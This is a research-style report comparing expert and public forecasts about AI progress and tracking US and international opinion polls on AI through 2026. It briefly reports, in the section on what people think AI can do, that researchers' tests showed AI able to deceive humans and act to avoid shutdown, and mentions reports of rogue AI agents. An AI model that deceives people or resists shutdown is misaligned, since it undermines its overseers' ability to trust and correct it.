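Disagreement within each group is large too. Murphy and colleagues split the variation in forecasts into how unsure each person was and how much people's central estimates differed. The split was 49% to 51% for experts and 37% to 63% for the public, so members of the public were surer of their own answers relative to how much they disagreed. An official who consults one expert about driverless cars could easily hear a forecast of 10% or 40%, a wider gap than the one between the typical expert and the typical layperson.

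### The scenario question

One capability question seems to contradict the rest. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and no freelance programmer can outperform it. On average, the public gave this scenario 26% and experts gave it 23%.

The question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The answers are therefore not the probability of each scenario, although the institute's own report at first presented them that way. Someone who expects a borderline case, with the panel certain to split evenly over "rapid", should answer 50%. So should someone who thinks it equally likely that everybody or nobody will choose it. The institute revised both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*,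 after the blogger titotal convinced it of the error.

The scenarios cause another problem. Even the slow one includes AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. A respondent who expected AI to stay exactly as it was in 2025 had no better option than "slow", even though they expected far less than it described. The institute asked for the best match rather than a perfect one, so these respondents could still answer, but the results don't separate them from people who expected slow progress. Given these problems, a difference of three percentage points is weak evidence that the public expects faster progress, especially since the same members of the public gave much lower forecasts than experts for FrontierMath.

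### Close on next year, far apart on the 2030s

Expert and public forecasts for FrontierMath differ by 4 percentage points for 2025, 17 for 2027 and 25 for 2030. For AI-discovered drugs, the public's forecasts are higher than the experts' at first but much lower by the end. In both cases, experts expect growth to continue for longer.

The pattern is even clearer for METR's time horizon. When the Forecasting Research Institute's April–May 2026 survey of the panel began, the best model's 80% horizon, the length of tasks it could complete with 80% success, was about an hour and a half. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were nearly the same, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. But the median forecasts for when AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

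The public's median answers imply that the horizon will double in about eight months and then take another decade to grow by a factor of 2.7. The experts' answers also imply a slowdown, but a milder one. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no individual holds exactly this pair of views. Still, members of the public who had just read the current figure expected almost as much progress as experts did over the rest of the year. They seem mainly to have doubted that the trend would last.

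Experts with low FrontierMath forecasts often wrote that the fastest progress was over and that AI was approaching the flat end of an S-curve, while those with high forecasts pointed to how quickly scores had risen. The typical layperson may therefore resemble a sceptical expert more than someone who has missed the news, at least after reading LEAP's background notes.

### Nine months later

LEAP has so far repeated one of its original questions, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists divide their probability among the levels of a scale, borrowed from the writer Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by their impact. The scale nominally has ten levels, but LEAP offers only the top six. Level 5 is the technology of the month (a leading brand of windscreen wiper), level 7 the technology of the decade (credit cards), level 8 that of the century (electricity) and level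 9 that of the millennium (agriculture). Level 10 is an event comparable to the rise of humans.

The institute multiplies each level by the probability a person gives it and adds up the results. Someone who puts 30% on level 7, 50% on level 8 and 20% on level 9 has an expected level of 7.9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the averages changed as follows:

| Expected level of impact by 2040 | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
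|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. That is a noticeable change for nine months, and it also shows in which outcome people thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025, but by 2026 they too most often chose "technology of the century."

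The superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the public's gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. We would expect this if beliefs spread outwards from the best informed and had not yet reached the public. But the superforecasters may not have learned anything from the experts. Both groups had watched the same models come out, and skilled forecasters may have needed less time to take them into account.

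Many individual changes also cancel out in the averages. Among all participants, 15% raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. The comparison includes only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, and people who stay on a panel for nine months may follow AI more closely than those who leave. The institute considers the question too subjective to resolve, so no later event will show who was right.

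### How the forecasts have turned out

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (*Wave 2*, 2025). It asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave a 20% chance for 2030 and 60% for 2040. The median for 2027 should be no higher than 20%, because anything solved by 2027 would also count as solved by 2030.

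On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its 10,000 agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which resolved one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still open, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes the statement on Alpöge's website, which says Alpöge found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 21 November, two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann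 hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

LEAP's question resolves to "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, credibly reports that AI found a solution or that humans who found one testify to substantial help from AI. The help counts as substantial only if a majority of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. If there is no credible report by the deadline, the question resolves to "no".

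There is a good case that both results meet the test of substantial help. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A report from the Clay institute could take longer. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of code and that an attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages. The forecast for 2027 could formally resolve to "no" even though AI has helped solve two of the problems.

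A 20% forecast isn't a mistake just because the event happened, since one in five such events should happen. But some experts did better than others. A quarter of them had given at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter had given 10% or less. A common scoring method squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Here, a 50% forecast scores 0.25, a 20% forecast scores 0.64, and a 10% forecast scores 0.81.

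The experts' written reasons suggest why their forecasts differed. Those with high forecasts most often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Those with low forecasts mostly didn't mention the claim, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. One instead cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. The DeepMind head was wrong about which company would solve Navier–Stokes but only a few months off on the date, so the experts who trusted this insider's claim did better than those who ignored it.

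A single famous success could be misleading, because panelists also made forecasts on lower-profile questions. One question asked for the highest FrontierMath score by the end of 2025. The public's median forecast was 27%, and the experts' was 31%. The best score had reached 29% by November, so the public's forecast was already too low, but the experts' could still prove correct.

The time-horizon forecasts for the end of 2026 went out of date even faster. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That passed the public's median and came within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months left in the year. If the 80% horizon doubles every six to seven months, as METR estimates for its long-run trend, it would reach around seven hours by the end of the year and pass eight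 early in 2027. Even the superforecasters' date of 2028 would then be too late, and the public's would be a decade too late. The trend may slow, as most of the panel predicted.

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Murphy and colleagues note that the experts had been more optimistic about AI progress than the superforecasters, and that both groups had significantly underestimated it.

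Forecasters don't always underestimate. In a separate survey, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on AI benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The respondents presumably follow AI closely, and they seem to have overestimated how much everyone else did.

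On the evidence so far, experts are an imperfect benchmark for judging the public's beliefs about AI. If experts also expect too little of AI, the gap between the two groups understates how wrong the public is. Agreement between them doesn't show that either is right, since they can share the same error.

### Which experts expect the most?

The type of expert makes little difference to the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of the four types on each of the 68 forecasts, making 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The results don't clearly show economists doubting AI or people in the industry overselling it, as their reputations would suggest. However, each type had fewer than a hundred people in the second survey, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences.

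Superforecasters differ from experts a little more. They expected less progress than experts on 26% of the forecasts and more on 4%, and were indistinguishable on the rest. Their median forecast was that driverless cars would make 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, against 20% for experts and 12% for the public. But they forecast a higher share of sales for AI-discovered drugs in 2040, at 45% against the experts' 25%. By spring 2026 they also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than experts did. It was fair to call superforecasters sceptical about AI in 2025, but that description now needs exceptions.

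These results don't show what insiders think. Staff of the leading laboratories made up 18% of the experts the institute invited but only 8% of those who responded. The researchers gave the laboratory staff's answers extra weight when calculating medians but not when testing for differences between types of expert. And an "industry" expert may work for a company that has never trained a frontier model.

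Public statements by company leaders suggest a much larger gap. In January 2025, Sam Altman expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The same month, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median expert's median date for that agreement was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

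Part of that gap comes from different definitions of AGI. LEAP's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Altman might say AGI has arrived well before a system meets that standard, but definitions alone can't easily explain a difference of more than twenty years. Company leaders are also a small group who have staked their careers on AI, so their views may not be typical even of their own staff.

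Company leaders have a mixed record of predicting AI progress. DeepMind's head was nearly right about Navier–Stokes, but Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI would probably exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Several months after that date, the best model METR had measured still failed at one in five software tasks of about three hours. Experts have some reason to discount what company leaders say, though doing so made them less accurate on the Millennium problems.

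### What people expect AI to do to society

The best-known comparison of experts and the public is a 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts. It mostly measured what effects people expected AI to have. Among the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts were also more hopeful about medical care, the economy and education. These figures can't show that the public underrates what AI can do, because people can fear AI's effects and still rate its abilities highly.

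Pew's survey does help to check LEAP's sample. In spring 2026 the institute asked about AI's effect on the country over the same period, and 57.5% of experts expected it to be positive, almost exactly Pew's figure. But so did 42.0% of LEAP's public, 25 percentage points more than in Pew's survey. Public opinion may have changed between the surveys, and small differences in wording can matter, but the most likely explanation is that people who volunteer for months of forecasting about AI think better of it than most Americans do.

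People can be hopeful about AI's overall effect and still have serious worries. About seven in ten of LEAP's experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but nearly as many thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Two-thirds of the public agreed about relationships. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050.

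*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found much less optimism in both groups than Pew did. The paper appeared in November 2026, but its survey dates from 2025 and covered 76 AI practitioners, who research or build AI for a living, and 212 members of the public. Among the public, 83% saw AI's current effect on society as negative and 77% expected its future effect to be negative. Among practitioners, the figures were 46% and 51%.

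These percentages don't apply to any wider population, because Loakman and Lin found respondents through university mailing lists, industry contacts, Reddit and a site where people exchange survey answers. Most respondents lived in Europe, and 30% of the public group worked in technology. People angry about AI may also be more likely to answer an unpaid survey about it. Pew found a gap in the same direction, so the gap between practitioners and the public is more believable than the percentages themselves.

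Loakman and Lin also asked whether AI can be creative, which is closer to a question about capability. Most people in both groups thought not, but 74% of the public rejected the idea strongly, compared with 32% of practitioners. This gap may reflect different definitions of creativity rather than different beliefs about what AI can do. A practitioner who thinks creativity means combining ideas in new ways and a novelist who thinks it requires having something to express could agree on how good an AI-written story was and still give opposite answers.

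## How have public views changed since ChatGPT?

Repeated polls of random samples are a better guide to how public views have changed than LEAP, whose public participants are unusual in having agreed to spend months forecasting AI. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Americans have heard much more about AI, and more of them have used it each year. Their concern jumped between 2022 and 2023 and then mostly levelled off. Their beliefs about what AI can do are much harder to trace, because pollsters have rarely asked the same question about them twice.

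### Awareness, use and concern

Pew has the longest comparable record. The table combines Pew's data on concern (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026), ChatGPT use (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), and how much people had heard (Stanford HAI).

| Share of US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
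| Have heard "a lot" about AI | – | 26% | – | – | 47% | – |
| Have used ChatGPT | – | – | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2022 and 2023, when fewer than one in five adults had tried ChatGPT. Since then, the share of users has more than doubled, while concern has hardly changed. News about AI therefore probably contributed more to the jump than personal experience did. Some of the growth in use between 2025 and 2026 may have occurred because Pew began asking about several chatbots together, but that can't explain the growth before 2025.

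In 2021, about twice as many Americans were mainly concerned about AI as were mainly excited. The ratio had passed five to one by 2023 and was nearly six to one by June 2026.

Average concern about AI has been flat since 2023, but two age groups have moved sharply in opposite directions. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults have also heard the most about AI. Stanford HAI reports that 62% of them had heard a lot in 2025, up 29 points in three years, compared with 32% of people aged 65 and over, up 13 points. The gap between these two groups thus roughly doubled, from 14 points to 30.

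Pew's question about concern compares two feelings without measuring the strength of either, so someone who was mildly worried in 2023 and is terrified now gives the same answer both times. A survey that asked about emotions separately did find that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

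### How many Americans use AI?

Estimates from 2026 of how many Americans don't use AI range from 22% to 51%. In February, 51% told Pew that they did not use chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. That month, 63% told YouGov (2026) that they had used AI, though only 23% used it regularly, so at most 37% had never used it. In March, 27% of respondents to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) volunteered that they had never used AI tools. The lowest figure, 22%, comes from an October poll in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

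Much of this range probably comes from differences in the questions. Pew asked about chatbots, while the other pollsters asked about AI more generally. A person who tried an image generator once in 2024 could truthfully tell YouGov that she had used AI and tell Pew that she doesn't use chatbots. Some people also use AI without counting it as AI use. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least 11% of adults read those summaries but don't use chatbots. Another 10% weren't sure whether they read them.

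Each pollster's own figures show AI use growing. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and to analyse data from 17% to 27%. Use for school or work projects barely changed, going from 24% to 27%. Navigator Research found that 56% used AI every week in October 2026, seven points more than in December. But only 24% of adults told Pew in February that they used chatbots every day, and people mostly use AI to search for information, which reveals little about whether it can do a day of a programmer's work.

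### Expectations kept getting worse

Concern levelled off in Pew's series, but Americans' expectations about AI's effects became more negative. In April 2025, 44% of adults told Quinnipiac University that they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 38% expected the reverse. By March 2026 the split was 55% to 34%. The later poll's margin of error was about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the eleven-point rise. But the share with no opinion also fell, from 18% to 11%, so previously undecided people could account for up to seven of those points, and at least four must have come from people who had expected more good than harm.

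Three pollsters also found that more people now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University found a rise from 56% to 70% in eleven months. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. But only 30% of Quinnipiac's employed respondents were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, although that was up from 21%.

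Expected job losses are not a reliable sign that people have noticed AI becoming more capable. Some surely have, but others could expect losses simply because employers keep announcing them.

### Why do polls disagree?

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five 2026 surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. In all five, more people answered negatively than positively, but the gap varied a lot. Roser attributes the variation mainly to whether pollsters offer a middle answer. When they do, many people choose it, and the share with a positive view shrinks.

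Comparing several questions from 2026 makes the effect easy to see. The May figures come from an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| Poll and question | Negative | Positive | Neither, or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June: more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Pew, February: effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 44% |
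| Pew, February: effect on you personally | 31% | 23% | 46% |
| Quinnipiac, March: more harm or more good in daily life | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Economist/YouGov, May: pessimistic or optimistic | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Navigator, October: unfavourable or favourable | 45% | 46% | 9% |

Within five months, Pew's panel alone produced ratios of negative to positive answers of 5.8, 2.5 and 1.3. A politician or company could therefore quote Pew accurately to show either that Americans dread AI or that they have mixed views.

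Quinnipiac offered no middle answer. Its negative share was only three points higher than Pew's in June, but its positive share was 25 points higher. If the two questions measured the same attitude, most of Pew's middle group would lean positive when pressed. But the questions differ, and a person can expect AI to do some good in her own life and still be more worried than excited about it. Even so, it would be a mistake to count everyone who declined to call themselves mainly excited as an opponent of AI.

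Small differences in phrasing may matter. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew gave a short definition and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", while it now simply asks about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew still treats the answers as one trend.

Poll results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random, by calling random phone numbers or inviting people at random addresses to join a panel. This excluded the many polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Some people on those panels answer carelessly to collect a payment. Roser's example is an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to its random panel, 3% agreed. Careful opt-in polls can still give useful results about common opinions, but surprising answers from small minorities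 deserve suspicion.

Two polls in 2026 found similar shares of people who thought AI was moving too fast, but the rest of their answers differed. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in September 64% told the AP-NORC Center that it was developing too quickly in the United States, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Pew's respondents could also choose "not sure", and 16% did. Among people who expressed a view, 75% of Pew's respondents thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about 66% of AP-NORC's. AP-NORC also found more people who thought AI was developing too slowly, at 8% against Pew's 2%. Its question mentioned the United States, which may have reminded some of them of competition with China. In the Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said "too fast".

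The magazine Humanist Perspectives cites a 2023 survey in which about 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast. Comparing that figure with one from a different pollster in 2026 isn't enough to establish a trend, though opinion may well have hardened since 2023.

### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026, heads of leading AI laboratories called for a slowdown, and reports of rogue AI agents circulated widely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development but not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

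Answers to the harm-or-good question barely changed despite September's news. Quinnipiac repeated it in a September poll, also released as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 53% expected more harm than good, compared with 55% in March. The same poll found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's polls on AI in April 2025 and March 2026 have no comparable figure, so it is unclear whether September's news raised this concern.

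Then opinion seemed to improve. In September, Navigator Research found that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. By the first days of October, the figures were 46% and 45%. If each poll had about a thousand respondents, the four-point rise in favourable views could be due to chance, but the six-point fall in unfavourable views is less likely to be.

Among the groups Navigator describes, Republicans and men over 55 moved the most, and both mostly returned to where they had been. The net favourability of AI among Republicans (favourable minus unfavourable) was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 in October. Among the older men it was +10, −10 and +12. The September news may have caused a short dip, or Navigator may have drawn an unusually negative sample that month. Either way, a journalist who had only the September and October polls would have seen a surge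 in enthusiasm, even though net favourability in these groups was almost the same in December and October.

### What do people think AI can already do?

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the most direct test so far, a quiz that 2,000 American adults took in the autumn of 2025. The polling firm ran the survey for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Respondents saw a list of abilities and said whether AI already had each one, would gain it within some period, or never would. Out of 16 answers, 24% of respondents got at least 12 right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer.

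Many people knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly, and that it could not run a successful company. But just under half knew it could deceive humans, and fewer knew it could act to avoid a shutdown. People have seen recommendations and translations for years in products they use, while evidence of deception and resistance to shutdown has come mainly from researchers' tests. This fits Rogers's idea of observability.

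Some of the quiz's answers are debatable. Bryson Gillette counted genuine emotions among the things AI cannot have, which is as much a philosophical position as a fact. The correct answer to the item about running a company may also change soon, and anyone who reuses the quiz would then have to decide whether people who still give the old answer have become less well informed.

People who scored well on the quiz were more worried. Among high scorers, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because someone who answers "not sure" throughout scores low and also rejects fewer things. People who called themselves advanced or expert held views similar to those of low scorers. High scorers used AI about as often as adults in general.

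*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses another poll, which asked what AI does when it answers a question. Of the respondents, 45% chose looking up the exact answer in a database, 28% chose guessing the next words from learned patterns (the expected answer), 21% chose following a prewritten script, and 6% chose a human in the background writing each answer. Random clicking among the four options would produce 25% for each, so the public did barely better than chance, and regular users did no better, at 27%. The 6% who chose a human writer could be largely careless respondents. Mishra notes that this misconception was about equally common across demographic groups, which careless clicking would also produce.

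People who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will trust it too much on facts, because a database wouldn't invent a reference. They will also expect too little of it on new problems, because no database contains the proof of an unproved theorem. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so this theory is less wrong than it was in 2022.

### Comparisons with people

In July 2026, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* asked 1,110 members of its opt-in panel whether AI thinks better or worse than various people. Asked to compare AI with the average person, 33% said it thinks better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether AI thinks better (30%) or worse (29%) than college professors. They rated AI above people on factual questions (44% to 18%) and, more narrowly, on complex reasoning (33% to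 28%), but below people on creativity (25% to 37%).

These answers reflect beliefs about people and about the word "thinking" as well as beliefs about AI. AI's lead over the average toddler was only 45 points, so many respondents must have doubted that it was better at thinking than a two-year-old. Most of them probably meant that AI doesn't think at all. 52% said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say this, even though they don't have a higher opinion of AI and were less likely to rate it above most of the other public figures on the list.

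People who use AI a lot rated it higher on all three kinds of question, though this may be because people who think well of AI use it more. In the *ITDF LLM User Report* (2025), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future research centre, 49% of language model users thought the models were smarter than themselves.

Few pollsters have asked the public more than once how capable AI is. Gallup has, and it reports that Americans increasingly see AI as comparable to people but not better, which fits a public that is slowly raising its estimate of AI. The closest other repeated question is how often people can trust information generated by AI. In March 2026, 21% of respondents told Quinnipiac University that they could trust it most or almost all of the time, and 76% said only some of the time or hardly ever. Those figures had barely changed in a year, even as more people used AI for research.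 But distrust may concern the companies behind AI as much as its accuracy, so the stable figures don't prove that people failed to notice better answers.

### When do people expect superhuman AI?

In polls, the public can seem to expect advanced AI sooner than experts do. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 49% of American adults expected expert-level AI within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The survey described expert-level AI as autonomous systems that match skilled people across a wide range of tasks, including original research and corporate strategy. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* also reports that the median American adult expects general, human-level and superhuman AI soon. That survey left all three terms undefined to capture people's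 own understanding of them.

These results are hard to reconcile with LEAP, whose public participants gave a median date of 2037 for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. A system that matched experts in research and strategy would surely have passed that milestone, so the two groups disagree by about a decade. Differences between the samples may explain some of this, but respondents were also given different information. LEAP's participants read about current performance and gave estimates for a specific test. The Future of Life Institute's respondents read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or weeks. Someone who had never thought about the subject might reasonably conclude that both would arrive soon.

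The public also expected advanced AI soon before ChatGPT. In a survey published in January, Zhang (2019) found that the American public gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI about as able as people, within ten years. Hardly anyone then had seen a computer write a competent essay. Respondents may have based their estimate on films, or thought of ten years as a long time. A poll in which half the country expects superhuman AI soon is weak evidence that the public has caught up with recent progress, because the public gave similar answers before it happened.

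### Is the American pattern typical?

Outside the United States, the best repeated survey is the Ipsos AI Monitor, which covered 30 countries in 2025. Stanford HAI's report gives the share of respondents who agreed with each of four statements from the survey.

| Share who agreed, average across countries | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
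| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| They will profoundly change my daily life in 3–5 years | 60% | 66% | 66% | 67% |
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | 64% | 67% | 67% | 68% |

Nervousness in the Ipsos series rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023 and then levelled off, almost exactly as concern did in Pew's American series. Either series could be misleading on its own, because Pew changed its wording at some point after 2021 and Ipsos changed its set of countries. But these changes are unlikely to have produced the same false jump in the same interval, so the rise was very probably real and not confined to the United States.

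Americans became less excited about AI after 2021, while the average share of people in Ipsos's international surveys who saw "more benefits than drawbacks" rose every year. Between 2022 and 2025, the share rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, although both countries remained less positive than much of Asia and Latin America. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower than in the United States in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed.

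Countries differ most over AI's effect on work. In the United States, 67% of respondents expected AI to eliminate jobs, as did 68% in Canada. More than 60% in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and India expected it to create more jobs than it eliminated. Expectations of change are highest in Southeast Asia, where more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore thought AI would profoundly change their lives within a few years. Malaysians may expect more from new technology in general, or their online samples may contain too many young, urban and educated people, a problem that Stanford HAI's report mentions for another international survey. The results therefore don't show that Malaysians know more than Americans about what AI can do.

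Averages can also hide sudden changes in individual countries. Nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while the global figure rose by two.

### How long is the public's perception lag?

Polls that track concern about AI can't measure perception lag, because they don't record when people noticed that AI had gained an ability. Concern in Pew's polls has been flat since 2023, but the public could have followed every advance in that time or stopped paying attention after first encountering ChatGPT. Either explanation could also fit the Ipsos results, in which agreement with the statement about profound change has stayed at 66% or 67% since 2023 while AI has improved greatly.

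A single quiz about current abilities can show the minimum lag between AI gaining an ability and the public believing it. Suppose AI first managed some task in January 2024, and 45% of adults knew this in October 2025. If we count the public as believing something once half of adults do, the lag was already 21 months and still growing. A pollster would have to repeat the question until the share reached 50% to measure the full lag. The Future of Life Institute's questions on deception and shutdown would suit this method, since fewer than half of Americans answered either correctly in 2025.

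In existing polls, the best hint of a lag comes from a March 2026 Quinnipiac University survey, in which 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said slower. If people's expectations had been right on average, the "faster" and "slower" groups should have been about the same size, but the "faster" group was about six times as large. Generation Z claimed the most knowledge of AI, but 54% of them said "faster", the same share as among baby boomers.

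But people often misremember what they used to expect, and "development" could mean new abilities, new products or more AI-generated videos. The answer also doesn't show whether their current beliefs are accurate, since someone can be astonished by AI's progress and still hold beliefs that are two years out of date. A yearly series would help, but Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. One of the few exceptions it found is a YouGov question about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. The question has no deadline, so someone who expects this next year and someone who expects it in 500 years would both answer yes.

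## How do lawmakers and officials form their beliefs about AI?

Some lawmakers and officials hear about new AI abilities early, which fits the simple account in which beliefs pass from insiders to elites and then to the public. But few officials can judge a new model for themselves, so they depend on briefings, hearings, staff, outside evaluators, voters, the press and whatever AI products they happen to use. In most of these channels, someone with interests of their own decides what officials hear.

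### How Mythos reached Congress

A private briefing can give officials unpublished details and sometimes a demonstration, but the company or agency giving it chooses what to include. The best-documented case involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in early April 2026 but withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). The company also briefed the Trump administration about the model, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

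Members of Congress could read the Mythos announcement at the same time as everyone else. By 16 April, many attendees at a House roundtable were openly worried about the model, according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the witnesses whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". The founder of a technology think tank answered that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

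The House Homeland Security Committee learned more in stages, starting with its staff. On 23 April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the staff separate classified briefings, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). On 13 May, about five weeks after the public announcement, Anthropic showed committee members Mythos working through software flaws in a live, closed-door demonstration. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*, three of the members most responsible for the subject missed it: the committee's top Democrat and the leaders of both parties on its cybersecurity subcommittee. Staff were due to brief one of them.

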